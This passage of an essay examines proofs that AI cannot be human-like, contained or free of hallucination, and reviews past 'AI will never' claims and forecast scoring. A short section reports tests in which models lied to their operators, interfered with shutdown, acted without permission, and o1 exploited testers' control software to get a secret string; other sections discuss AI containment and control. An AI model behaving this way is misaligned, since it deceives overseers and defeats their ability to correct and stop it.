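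Even if Lucas were right, his conclusion would rule out very little that matters in practice. He expected machines to surpass people in nearly all respects, and called the question each one fails on "rather niggling". Recent papers on the same theme tend to state the limits of their conclusions. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) proves that for any AI checker there is some truth it can't verify, but adds that AI systems may still discover scientific truths unknown to humanity, and that people have similar limits. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) says it does not attempt to separate AI from human reasoning. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) disputes that machines have the limit Lucas described at all. It argues that Gödel's formula demands more than consistency itself requires, and that a standard system of arithmetic can verify its own consistency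 in the ordinary sense.

### The hardest case and the case at hand

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) contains the most ambitious recent proof against human-like AI. The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to train a program to behave like a person. Dr. Ingenia has perfect data on how people behave in different situations and may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. To succeed, the method only has to find, with some reasonable probability, a program that picks human-like behavior slightly more often than chance.

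Their proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver sees inputs, each paired with a 0 or a 1, and must decide whether some small, fast program predicts every answer or no small program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is intractable, meaning the work required grows impractically fast as the inputs get longer. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, the solver could run it on the puzzle's examples and test whether the resulting program beats chance. That would solve the puzzle quickly, so no such method exists. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind.

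Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap in the proof. The solver runs Dr. Ingenia's method on the puzzle's examples, which needn't resemble human behavior, so a method could learn well from records of people and still fail on the puzzle. The proof establishes only that no fast method can learn from every possible source of examples, which computer scientists already knew. Human behavior is just one source, and it has a great deal of structure. For instance, records of people playing chess reflect the rules of chess.

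Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out tasks that programs can already learn. Nothing in the mathematics is specific to people, so the same proof would show that no one can train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection that a neural network learned to classify well in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

A defender might reply that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, including ones whose results look random, so human behavior contains unlearnable parts. Guerzhoy answers that the data may include the steps people write down, which would make learning easier. If someone deliberately removed those steps, or the secret key a person used to encrypt a message, nobody could learn to predict the output, but we wouldn't learn much about human intelligence from that. He doesn't claim to have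 shown that human-like AI is possible. A proof that it is impossible would need a mathematical description of human behavior, which nobody has.

Van Rooij and colleagues allow that learning might succeed in trivially simple situations but hold that it can't scale up to realistic ones. Showing that a task is "intractable" doesn't support a claim about "the next few decades", because a result about how work grows with size doesn't specify the size at which the task becomes infeasible. Language models already predict the next word of human writing far better than chance, which is some evidence that human behavior is not the worst case.

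The theorem also depends on a widely believed but unproven conjecture that certain problems have no fast solution. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, thinks this assumption is hard to reconcile with the existence of people. If physical processes on Earth produced beings who use language, and producing such beings is intractable, then either the conjecture is false or something exponentially unlikely happened here. His survey of skeptical arguments finds that a surprising number amount to a claim about learning. According to these arguments, a program could use language as people do, but current kinds of model could not learn to do so from a feasible amount of data. That claim is much more open to evidence than the claim that no program could do this.

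### Checking every program and checking one

Arguments that AI can't be made safe often begin with Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will finish running. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) extends this result to harm. Suppose a checker could always tell whether running a given program would harm people. For any program Q, one can write a new program that runs Q in isolation and then, if Q finishes, does something harmful. The new program harms people exactly when Q finishes, so the checker could be used to tell whether any program finishes, which contradicts Turing's result.

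Alfonseca and colleagues apply this theorem to superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. They assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program on any input, and that its language must include at least one harmful operation. They conclude that containing it is "in principle, impossible".

But their definition of containment is strict, because the control system must stop the machine whenever it would do harm and let it run whenever it wouldn't. The theorem doesn't rule out a more cautious control system that runs only the programs someone has proved harmless. Such a system would block some harmless programs but never let a harmful one through. As the title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) indicates, the actual limitation is that some safe programs will go without a certificate.

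The theorem also doesn't prove anything about any particular program. Alfonseca and colleagues use the example of very simple machines, which they classify by their number of internal states. No single method can determine whether a machine eventually stops for machines with any number of states, but people can still find the answer for every machine of one small size. In 2016, about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge resolved them all, using different techniques for different machines. The longest-running five-state machine that stops does so after 47,176,870 steps.

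Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalizes Turing's result to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others don't. Alfonseca and colleagues infer from it that we might not even know when a superintelligence has arrived. By the same reasoning, no general method can determine which programs play legal chess, but people can easily recognize that a particular program does.

Engineers can therefore try to design a system together with a proof about it, as they already do for safety-critical uses such as train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues object that the technique works only for restricted programs, and that a machine meant to solve epidemics or poverty can't be so restricted. By contrast, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, a 2025 paper in Scientific Reports, proposes building AIs out of components with proven properties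 and requiring them to stop after a finite number of steps.

The pessimists may be right about today's models. A large language model contains billions of numbers set by training, and nobody knows how to prove much about what they do, or how to define "harm" in a programming language. These are strong reasons to doubt that anyone will soon prove a model safe, but they concern neural networks and human values, not the halting problem. A model that can't be proved safe may also still be safe, a distinction to keep in mind with a title such as *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026). Alfonseca and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, yet people open apps anyway. They doubt that the same practical confidence is justified for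 a superintelligence, but say that computability theory can't settle the question.

### Perfect and nearly perfect

A language model hallucinates when it states something false as though it were true. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) define a formal world in which a model hallucinates whenever its answer differs from the correct one. They prove that no model can learn every computable function, meaning every rule a program could follow to answer questions. They conclude that a model used as a general problem solver must sometimes hallucinate. They say the same is true of real models because the formal world is part of the real world.

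Theorems like this often use diagonalization. This method numbers all the models and all the questions, then defines the correct answer to each question as something other than the answer given by the model with the same number. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. But these correct answers are defined only to contradict the models, whereas the boiling point of water doesn't depend on any model's answer.

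The definition of hallucination is also stricter than the ordinary meaning. "I don't know" counts as a hallucination because it differs from the correct answer, although a user would usually be glad to hear it from a model that didn't know. A model that is wrong once in a billion questions still hallucinates under this definition. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this point in its title.

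*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from Xu and colleagues' theorem that developers should aim to reduce hallucination instead of eliminating it. It also infers that models need outside help, such as a search tool, because they can't fully correct themselves. This inference is weaker than it looks, because a model combined with a search tool is still a program and can't compute every computable function either. There are good practical reasons to give a model a search tool, but they come from experiments rather than from the theorem.

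Later work has been more careful to state which premises the conclusion depends on. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) puts the condition in its title, and *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) describes its results as "conditional obstructions" that don't have the scope of Gödel's theorems. The title of *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), however, states no condition.

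Claims about control can depend on an equally strict standard. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people can't fully control an advanced AI. One of his arguments uses the order "Disobey!", which an AI violates whether it obeys or disobeys. So no AI can carry out every possible order, but this doesn't show that people couldn't switch one off. His other arguments, about how hard it is to predict or understand a more intelligent system, deserve more weight, but they aren't theorems. A supporter could reply that near-perfect control of a superintelligence isn't good enough, because one failure might be fatal. That could be true, and how much it matters depends on how often failures would happen, which can't be worked out from the paradox.

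Some of these results resemble the mathematics of zero probabilities. Developers usually train a model to behave well by making some outputs more likely and others less likely, without reducing any output's probability to zero. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) studies the limits of such training. A harmful output that was possible before the training remains possible after it, just as no finite likelihood ratio can bring Ben's credence down to zero. A probability of one in a hundred is vastly different in practice from one in 10^30, but both are above zero. The same paper describes results from voting theory showing that no method of combining people's preferences can meet several fairness conditions at once. Countries still hold elections because a voting method can be useful without meeting all of those conditions.

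### The chance that the argument is wrong

Someone may examine a proof, find none of these gaps and still be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, work out how much this possibility matters. Let X be the outcome that an argument rules out, and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)

An argument that X is impossible shows only that X has zero probability if the argument is sound, or P(X | A) = 0. The probability of X is therefore at least the chance that the argument is unsound multiplied by the probability of X in that case. For example, if an argument is 99% likely to be sound, and X would have a probability of 10% if it were unsound, then X still has a probability of 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

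Suppose a reader is 90% confident that van Rooij and colleagues' proof is correct and applies to real AI, and would give human-like AI a 50% chance in the next few decades if the proof is wrong or doesn't apply. She should then give human-like AI at least a 5% chance (10% × 50%), which is far more than "astronomically unlikely". The same calculation applies to proofs that nobody can control AI, and gives a minimum probability that people do control it.

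The second term matters most when the argument produces a tiny number. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed. If the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening when the argument is flawed, its overall probability is about one in a million. Ord and colleagues developed the idea partly because people worried that particle colliders might create a black hole or some other object that would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 for a black-hole disaster. If his argument had even a one in a million chance of being flawed, that overall figure would hold only if the probability of disaster given a flaw were below 10^−34.

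Ord and colleagues collected evidence on how often careful people make mistakes:

- Journals had formally retracted about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers. A statistical model put the rate at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers never get retracted, so they treat such rates as a lower bound on serious flaws.
- Hospital staff got drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, although lives depended on the arithmetic.
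- In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, roughly 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

None of these figures measures the error rate of mathematical proofs, and hospital arithmetic is a poor guide to it. A closer comparison is the safety report for the RHIC, an American collider. One of its main analyses took about 30 steps to put the risk of a disaster below two in a billion per year. An error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error, far larger than the risk itself. The collider had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed an actual flaw in the report. It had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Their corrected analysis still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. A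 flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the formula requires an estimate of P(X | not-A) as well as the chance of a flaw.

Ord and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is usually the hardest part. They also answer the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out.

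A second argument helps if it doesn't depend on the first. Physicists expect any tiny black hole from a collider to evaporate. Even if that theory is wrong, cosmic rays would have created similar black holes in dense stars, and if such black holes were dangerous, they would have destroyed those stars long ago. The stars still exist. By contrast, two proofs that AI is uncontrollable would both fail if they used the same definition of control and that definition was wrong.

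### What a machine-checked proof removes

By late 2026, mathematicians and AI companies commonly publish computer-checked proofs. The author writes the definitions, premises and every step in a formal language such as Lean, and a program confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones. The checker can have bugs, like any software. Ord and colleagues mention an error that went unnoticed for nine years in a search routine in Java's standard libraries. But designers keep the crucial part of a proof checker small enough for people to inspect, and a separate program can recheck the proof. A reader who trusts the checker has practically no reason to doubt the deduction.

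Ord and colleagues identify three ways an argument can fail: the background theory may be inadequate, the model may not represent the situation, or the calculations may contain mistakes. Machine checking deals only with the third, and perfect arithmetic wouldn't have prevented either of the following errors. Lord Kelvin underestimated the age of the Earth because the physics of his day didn't include radioactivity, which is a failure of theory. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers' model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb released 15 megatons of energy instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

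Suppose an impossibility argument has a 99% chance of using an adequate theory, a 90% chance that its definitions capture the real question if the theory is adequate, and a 98% chance that its deduction is correct. Multiplying these gives an 87.3% chance that the argument is sound. If a program checks the deduction and raises the 98% to practically 100%, the chance that the argument is sound rises only to 89.1%, because most of the doubt was about the definitions.

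Very little doubt remains about the five-state machines, because the collaboration had a program check its proof and the formal definitions capture exactly what the question was about. "Human-like" and "harmful" have no such definitions. A proof checker would not test Alfonseca and colleagues' assumption about what a superintelligence must be able to do, because it only verifies that conclusions follow from premises. Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem could pass such a check in its general form, since Guerzhoy accepts that the proof can work if the method has to learn from any source of examples. But he objects that this is a different claim from the one about human behavior.

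Writing a proof in a formal language can still expose such problems. The author has to define every term, so a reader can see that human behavior never enters the theorem. Guerzhoy credits van Rooij and colleagues with stating their argument precisely enough for someone to find the flaw.

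## The record of claims that AI will never do something

Most people who say that AI will never do something give a reason rather than a proof, and later events show whether the reason was good enough. Such doubts go back at least to 1836, and many of the famous ones turned out to be wrong. That history should affect how much people trust the next such claim, but the size of the effect should depend on exactly what people said and which claims later writers chose to remember.

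### How to keep a fair record

A useful record of a claim includes its exact words, its date, the reason given, its strength, the event that would test it, and the outcome. Strength is the easiest to lose, because people repeating a claim tend to turn both "not in a century" and "not with this method" into "never". Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, tracked down the originals of many published predictions and often found that later sources had misreported them.

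Selection bias is a harder problem. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, labels each forecast either falsified or open, so it has no label for a forecast that came true. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also counts successes, and by September 2026 one of its five settled forecasts had come true. But it covers "the loudest public predictions about AI", which may well be less accurate than the quieter ones. The errors recorded on both sites come mostly from people who expected too much of AI. A list of famous "never" claims has the opposite bias, since many of them are famous only because a machine later proved them wrong.

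The bias can be very large. Suppose people have made 1,000 "never" claims and machines have so far refuted 100 of them. If writers remember half of the refuted claims and 1% of the rest, their list will contain 50 refuted claims and 9 others. The list will make it look as if about 85% of such claims fail, when only 10% have so far.

Claims that AI will never do something also lack a deadline. A prediction that something will happen by 1985 can be checked in 1986, but a "never" claim can only be proved wrong, so the count of failures can't fall. For these reasons, the well-known cases of chess, Go and language can't provide a failure rate, but they do show which kinds of arguments failed.

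### A chess machine with a man inside

In the 1820s and 1830s Johann Maelzel toured American cities with a chess-playing automaton dressed as a Turk. According to the Poe Museum (2017), Edgar Allan Poe was most bothered by Maelzel's hint that the machine itself had the intelligence to choose its moves. In an essay in the April 1836 Southern Literary Messenger, Poe correctly argued that a person was hiding inside.

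His best evidence was a twitch under the machine's shoulder, which always came about two seconds before the arm moved. If the opponent saw the twitch and quickly took back a move, the arm stayed still, even though Maelzel had done nothing. So somebody who could see the opponent's board was controlling the arm.

Poe also gave general reasons, which were much worse. He thought that a pure machine "would always win", because any principle that let it win one game would let it win every game. He also denied any analogy with Charles Babbage's calculating machine, because a chess player has to respond to the unpredictable will of an opponent (reprinted in Boylston Chess Club, 2011). Early chess programs refuted both points, since they often lost and could reply to whatever the opponent did. One lost to a ten-year-old beginner in October 1960, as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) reported in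 *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*.

The record should show that Poe denied only that one particular machine could play chess, and he was right. He said a real chess machine would be the most wonderful invention in history, but he didn't claim it was impossible.

### Dreyfus and the digital computer

Dreyfus made a much stronger claim in his paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He divided intelligent activity into four areas. He said digital computers could manage rote association, such as replacing words one at a time from a dictionary, and simple formal tasks, such as checkers, but could make only a little headway on complex formal tasks, such as chess and Go. He called everyday activities without fixed rules, such as translating natural language or recognizing varied patterns, "totally intractable".

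Dreyfus reasoned that people do the harder things with abilities that a digital computer lacks. They stay dimly aware of what they aren't attending to, separate the essential from the incidental, and tolerate ambiguity until they need precision. In chess, for example, whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead and who is attacking, and some of those things depend on which pieces are in danger. A person defines "danger" only as exactly as the move requires. Dreyfus thought that a program had to either use a crude definition and play badly, or use a complete one and get stuck in circular calculations.

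He concluded that "the boundary is near" and that significant progress in the two harder areas would require a completely different kind of computer, of which the brain was the only example.

*The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), by the mathematician and AI researcher Seymour Papert, was a furious reply to Dreyfus. Papert's main complaint was that when one algorithm failed, Dreyfus concluded that no algorithm could succeed. He also objected that Dreyfus ignored the size of computers, and asked whether a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better. Muehlhauser cites an estimate that a Samsung Galaxy S6, a phone from 2015, is 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704, which ran one of the chess programs Dreyfus criticized.

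Papert also arranged for Dreyfus to play a chess program by Richard Greenblatt, and Dreyfus lost badly. A newsletter printed the game with Dreyfus's own words that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that this had been a statement of fact, not a prediction. He was right about the wording, which describes the programs of 1965, but he had used that fact as evidence that the boundary was near. Papert argued that if Greenblatt's program didn't count as significant progress, the boundary lay beyond the chess skill of most people and was no threat to anyone's research, and that if it did count, Dreyfus's way of locating the boundary had already given a wrong answer.

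In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Digital computers now also translate languages and recognize varied patterns, which Dreyfus had classed as intractable, so his claim was false as applied to digital computers.

Dreyfus's claim was mostly true of the methods of 1965. Muehlhauser expected a bad paper but concluded that its criticisms were "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". He lists Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who examined the paper in *AI prediction case study 2*, among those who reached a similar view. Researchers at the time wrote rules by hand, and translation and pattern recognition improved greatly only when researchers trained neural networks on examples instead. Dreyfus had quoted a 1961 description of something much like a neural network. In it, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, imagined a computer whose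 components have no simple function individually and only do something useful as a group. Shannon and Dreyfus thought this might require a new type of machine, but a neural network runs as a program on an ordinary digital computer.

It is unclear which of the two claims Dreyfus meant. Muehlhauser thinks he often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed by the methods of the day. That reading is charitable, because Dreyfus also wrote in the paper that machines able to do the hard tasks "could not be digital computers". He made both claims in *What Computers Can't Do*, the 1972 book he expanded from the paper. He wrote there that reasons of principle prevent anyone from fully achieving AI. But he also wrote that he was criticizing only the attempt to program a ready-made adult intelligence, and that the psychology and computing of his time could not settle whether a computer could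 start like a child and learn. He doubted that it could, because he thought learning needs the same human abilities. If he had made only the narrower claim, he would have one of the best records of anyone who wrote about AI in those years.

Other early critics did worse. In a 1961 book, the librarian Mortimer Taube argued, partly from Gödel's theorem, that translation requires intuition and that computers can't have it. Muehlhauser stopped reading the book after four chapters. One of those chapters seemed to argue that machine learning is impossible, while admitting that some programs had already learned to play checkers.

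### Go in 1997

After Deep Blue's win, people who thought chess had been too easy a test pointed to Go, which has far more possible moves. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut guessed it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at Go. David Fotland, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, thought brute-force search was worthless for the game and a program would have to play smart, as a person does.

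AI took less than twenty years to beat the best Go players. According to the encyclopedia article *Computer Go*, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player.

Hut's guess can't be scored exactly, because "It might take a hundred years" allows for twenty and he gave no probability. Fotland's claim about method was right. AlphaGo did search ahead, but it used neural networks to judge positions and choose which moves to examine. The two men agreed about the obstacle, but Hut also seems to have assumed that nobody would find a way around it soon, which is a claim about researchers rather than Go.

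### What people said about language models

The journalist Robert Wright wrote about AI and language in 1983. Looking back in a book excerpt, Wright (2026) recalls assuming that people would have to deliberately build the connection between words and meanings into a machine. If that had been true, a program trained only to predict the next word could never have handled language well. Language models do handle it well after such training, without being given a dictionary. Wright quotes a 2018 lecture in which the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that such a system has plenty of linguistic knowledge, "but it wasn't put in by people".

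Later critics had seen language models work but argued that their abilities would stop at a certain point. In a 2022 interview, Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, gave the example that pushing a table also moves an object resting on it. LeCun thought that no text explains this, so no model trained on text alone would ever learn it, however large. Within about a year, language models were correctly answering that the object would move. He may have been right that people rarely write such things down, but it didn't follow that a model couldn't work them out from other writing about tables and pushing. The failure of this prediction doesn't settle his broader claim that language models alone won't lead to human-level intelligence.

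In a newspaper essay of March 2023, the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors wrote, more cautiously, that a program like ChatGPT might well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John won't talk to other people. Readers tried the sentence, and the program interpreted it correctly. Because the essay said only "might", this result counts less against it. No single sentence could test the essay's larger claim that such programs can't explain anything and reveal nothing about human language.

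In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted that AI would soon make major progress on unsolved problems in mathematics, and the psychologist Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) describes the episode in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Schmidt's forecast came true within fifteen months. In September 2026 AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, although formal validation could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

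The forecaster Robert de Neufville handled a similar claim better. In 2025 he wrote that even the strongest language models "still can't compete" with top human forecasters on social and political topics. He withdrew the claim a year later in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026). He had doubted that models could produce insights near the limits of human knowledge, but their results in mathematics had changed his mind.

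His original statement was probably true when he made it, and "still can't" was a good choice of words because it limited the claim to that time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs with a team of ten professionals, on a scale where a score below zero means the professionals did better. The programs scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, a statistically significant loss. In summer 2026 they scored −0.26, a difference that chance could easily explain. Four of the professionals still ranked above every individual program, so the best people may still be ahead.

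### Claims that AI would have no reason to misbehave

Some "never" claims are about motives. In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that people have a drive to dominate because they evolved as social animals competing for survival. They concluded that AI, which didn't evolve that way, wouldn't want to take over unless someone built the desire in. The psychologist Steven Pinker has similarly argued that intelligence is the ability to reach goals and doesn't supply any particular goal.

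Both premises are plausible, but a machine could resist or deceive people without any drive to dominate, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued to LeCun and Zador in an online debate the same year. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. LeCun thought designers would easily prevent such behavior.

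In tests that developers and outside testers reported in 2025 and 2026, models sometimes lied to the people they were working for, interfered with attempts to shut them down, or did things they didn't have permission to do. Often the model was trying to finish a task or avoid being replaced. In an earlier and milder case, OpenAI's o1 used the testers' own control software to get the secret string it was supposed to find.

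This refutes the claim that AI would have no reason to do such things, but not LeCun and Zador's claim about a drive to dominate, since none of these models needed such a drive to do them. Many of the tests deliberately put a model under pressure, so the rates of misbehavior in them aren't good estimates of the rates in ordinary use. The reports do show the mistake in this kind of argument, which rules out one cause of an outcome and then treats the outcome itself as ruled out.

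In 1963 Shannon considered what to do if machines got smarter than people and started to take over. Judging by the machines of the day and the difficulty of programming them, he answered that "this bridge is a long way in the future", if people ever had to cross it at all. He claimed that the problem was far off, not that it was impossible, and nothing that has happened since contradicts that claim.

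### Predictions that came too early

People who expected too much of AI have an equally long record of failed predictions, some just as embarrassing. A Wire Science article on failed AI "moonshots" lists many examples, starting with a Georgetown University and IBM team that expected in 1954 to perfect machine translation within a few years. Dreyfus and Muehlhauser give others.

| Prediction | Due | What happened |
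|---|---|---|
| Georgetown–IBM team, 1954: perfected machine translation | 1957–1959 | A 1966 government report found none "in immediate prospect" for general scientific text |
| Herbert Simon, 1957: a computer as world chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue won in 1997 |
| Simon, 1957: a computer proves an important new theorem | 1967 | Missed |
| Herbert Gelernter, 1960: machines prove interesting theorems in number theory | 1963 | Missed |
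| I. J. Good, 1962: machines that design ever better machines | 1978 | Missed |

Supporters sometimes overstated what AI programs had achieved. Gelernter's geometry program found a proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, and the cyberneticist Ross Ashby wrote that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed this proof. Dreyfus found that Pappus had published the same proof around the year 300.

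One of the two most quoted failures is the prediction by Simon, one of the founders of AI, that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Lists of failed predictions usually give its date as 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960 and notes that Simon was discussing which jobs it would make economic sense to automate. Simon expected people to keep an advantage in work in rough surroundings, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. Muehlhauser doubts that he meant a machine with full human intelligence, but the prediction as Simon worded it was false by 1980.

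In 1970, *Life* magazine attributed to Marvin Minsky a prediction that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in "three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The reporter got much else wrong, including Alan Turing's first name, and described a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor as fit to explore the moon alone. Both The Wire Science and the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions still present the words as Minsky's. They could instead have cited his incorrect published prediction from 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation".

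Not everyone shared the optimism. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42% thought that human-level machines were more than 50 years away. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, heard Minsky and the AI pioneer John McCarthy make their case in 1961 and told them he was "not at all converted". Muehlhauser guesses that, had he been around then, he might well have shared the optimism after less than 15 hours of study, but would probably have agreed with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40.

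Self-driving cars are a more recent example. In 2019 Elon Musk promised a million Tesla robotaxis on the road within about a year, but none were on the road by then. Uber, which had claimed for years that self-driving vehicles were the key to its future profits, sold its self-driving unit in late 2020. That year an MIT task force concluded that driverless systems would take at least a decade to deploy over large areas. That decade still has a few years left.

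An article in The Wire Science shows how easily a correction can go too far. It quotes an expert who thought the claim that DeepMind had solved protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, was "laughable". Two DeepMind researchers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for that work. The article also lists humanlike text as a moonshot, but it soon became the most widely used product of AI.

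### Forecasts with numbers

Forecasts with probabilities and dates avoid many of these problems. Organizers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers, so nobody can pick only the failed predictions afterward, and a numerical probability means the same thing when people repeat it.

In a 2022 tournament, 169 people made forecasts on 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the 38 questions with known answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Superforecasters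 had given this a probability of 2.3%, and the experts 8.6%.

These forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to get much cheaper than it did, and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

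Todd scored forecasts of AI progress, including his own, for the 18 months up to October 2026. In August 2025 he had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most people's forecasts, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had also expected AI to reach 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, and it reached 53% by the end of 2025. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium problem was about 2054. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

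Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and he suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen. The errors were mainly about what AI could do, since most forecasters were right that it wouldn't yet have large effects on economic output and employment.

Some optimists have also been wrong. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described extremely fast progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's authors, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July 2026, a preliminary update had put this nearer 75%. The scenario's predictions were too early, but much closer than those of most people who thought it absurd.

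### What a mistaken zero costs

The logarithmic score measures how good such forecasts are. If a forecaster gave probability p to what actually happened, the penalty is

penalty = −log₂(p)

The unit is the bit. A forecaster who gave the outcome 50% pays 1 bit, one who gave it 25% pays 2, and each further halving of the probability adds another. Certainty about the right answer costs nothing. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures for its four AI milestones give these penalties:

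| Outcome | Superforecasters | Penalty in bits | Experts | Penalty in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 3.4 | 21.4% | 2.2 |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 3.8 | 25% | 2.0 |
| QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 2.3 | 43.5% | 1.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 3.5 |
| Total | | 15.0 | | 9.0 |

The difference of 6 bits means that the experts' probabilities, multiplied together, come to about 65 times the superforecasters'. If the four results were independent, this would be a likelihood ratio, and someone who had trusted both groups equally on AI should now favor the experts by 65 to 1. The shift should be smaller in practice, because the results are closely related and one mistaken belief about the pace of AI could account for all of them.

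Someone who had given Olympiad gold one chance in a million would have received a penalty of about 20 bits on that question. Giving it zero would have made the penalty infinite, because −log₂(p) grows without limit as p approaches 0. Later successes could not offset an infinite penalty, since no penalty is below zero.

Other scores penalize a zero less severely. The Brier score squares the difference between the forecast and the result, so when something happens, a forecast of zero receives a penalty of 1 and a forecast of 2.3% receives about 0.95, which is nearly the same. But the infinite penalty under the logarithmic score reflects real consequences. Adding up logarithmic penalties amounts to multiplying the probabilities that a forecaster gave to everything that happened, and one zero makes the whole product zero. Anyone who compares forecasters by Bayes' theorem must then give no weight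 to the one who said zero, however good the rest of her record is. Similarly, a gambler who divides all her money among the possible outcomes in proportion to her credences, and bets nothing on the one that occurs, loses everything.

The score also rewards honesty. If an event has a 10% chance, a forecaster who reports 10% has an expected penalty of 0.47 bits. Reporting 1% raises the expected penalty to 0.68 bits, and reporting zero makes it infinite.

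Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster gains very little by understating a probability that is already as low as 1%. Reporting 0.1% instead of 1% improves her score by about 0.013 bits each time the event doesn't happen and worsens it by 3.3 bits when it does, so she has to be right about 254 times for every mistake to break even. Few people who say "never" about AI have made that many such claims, and fewer have kept track of them.

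### What the record can and can't support

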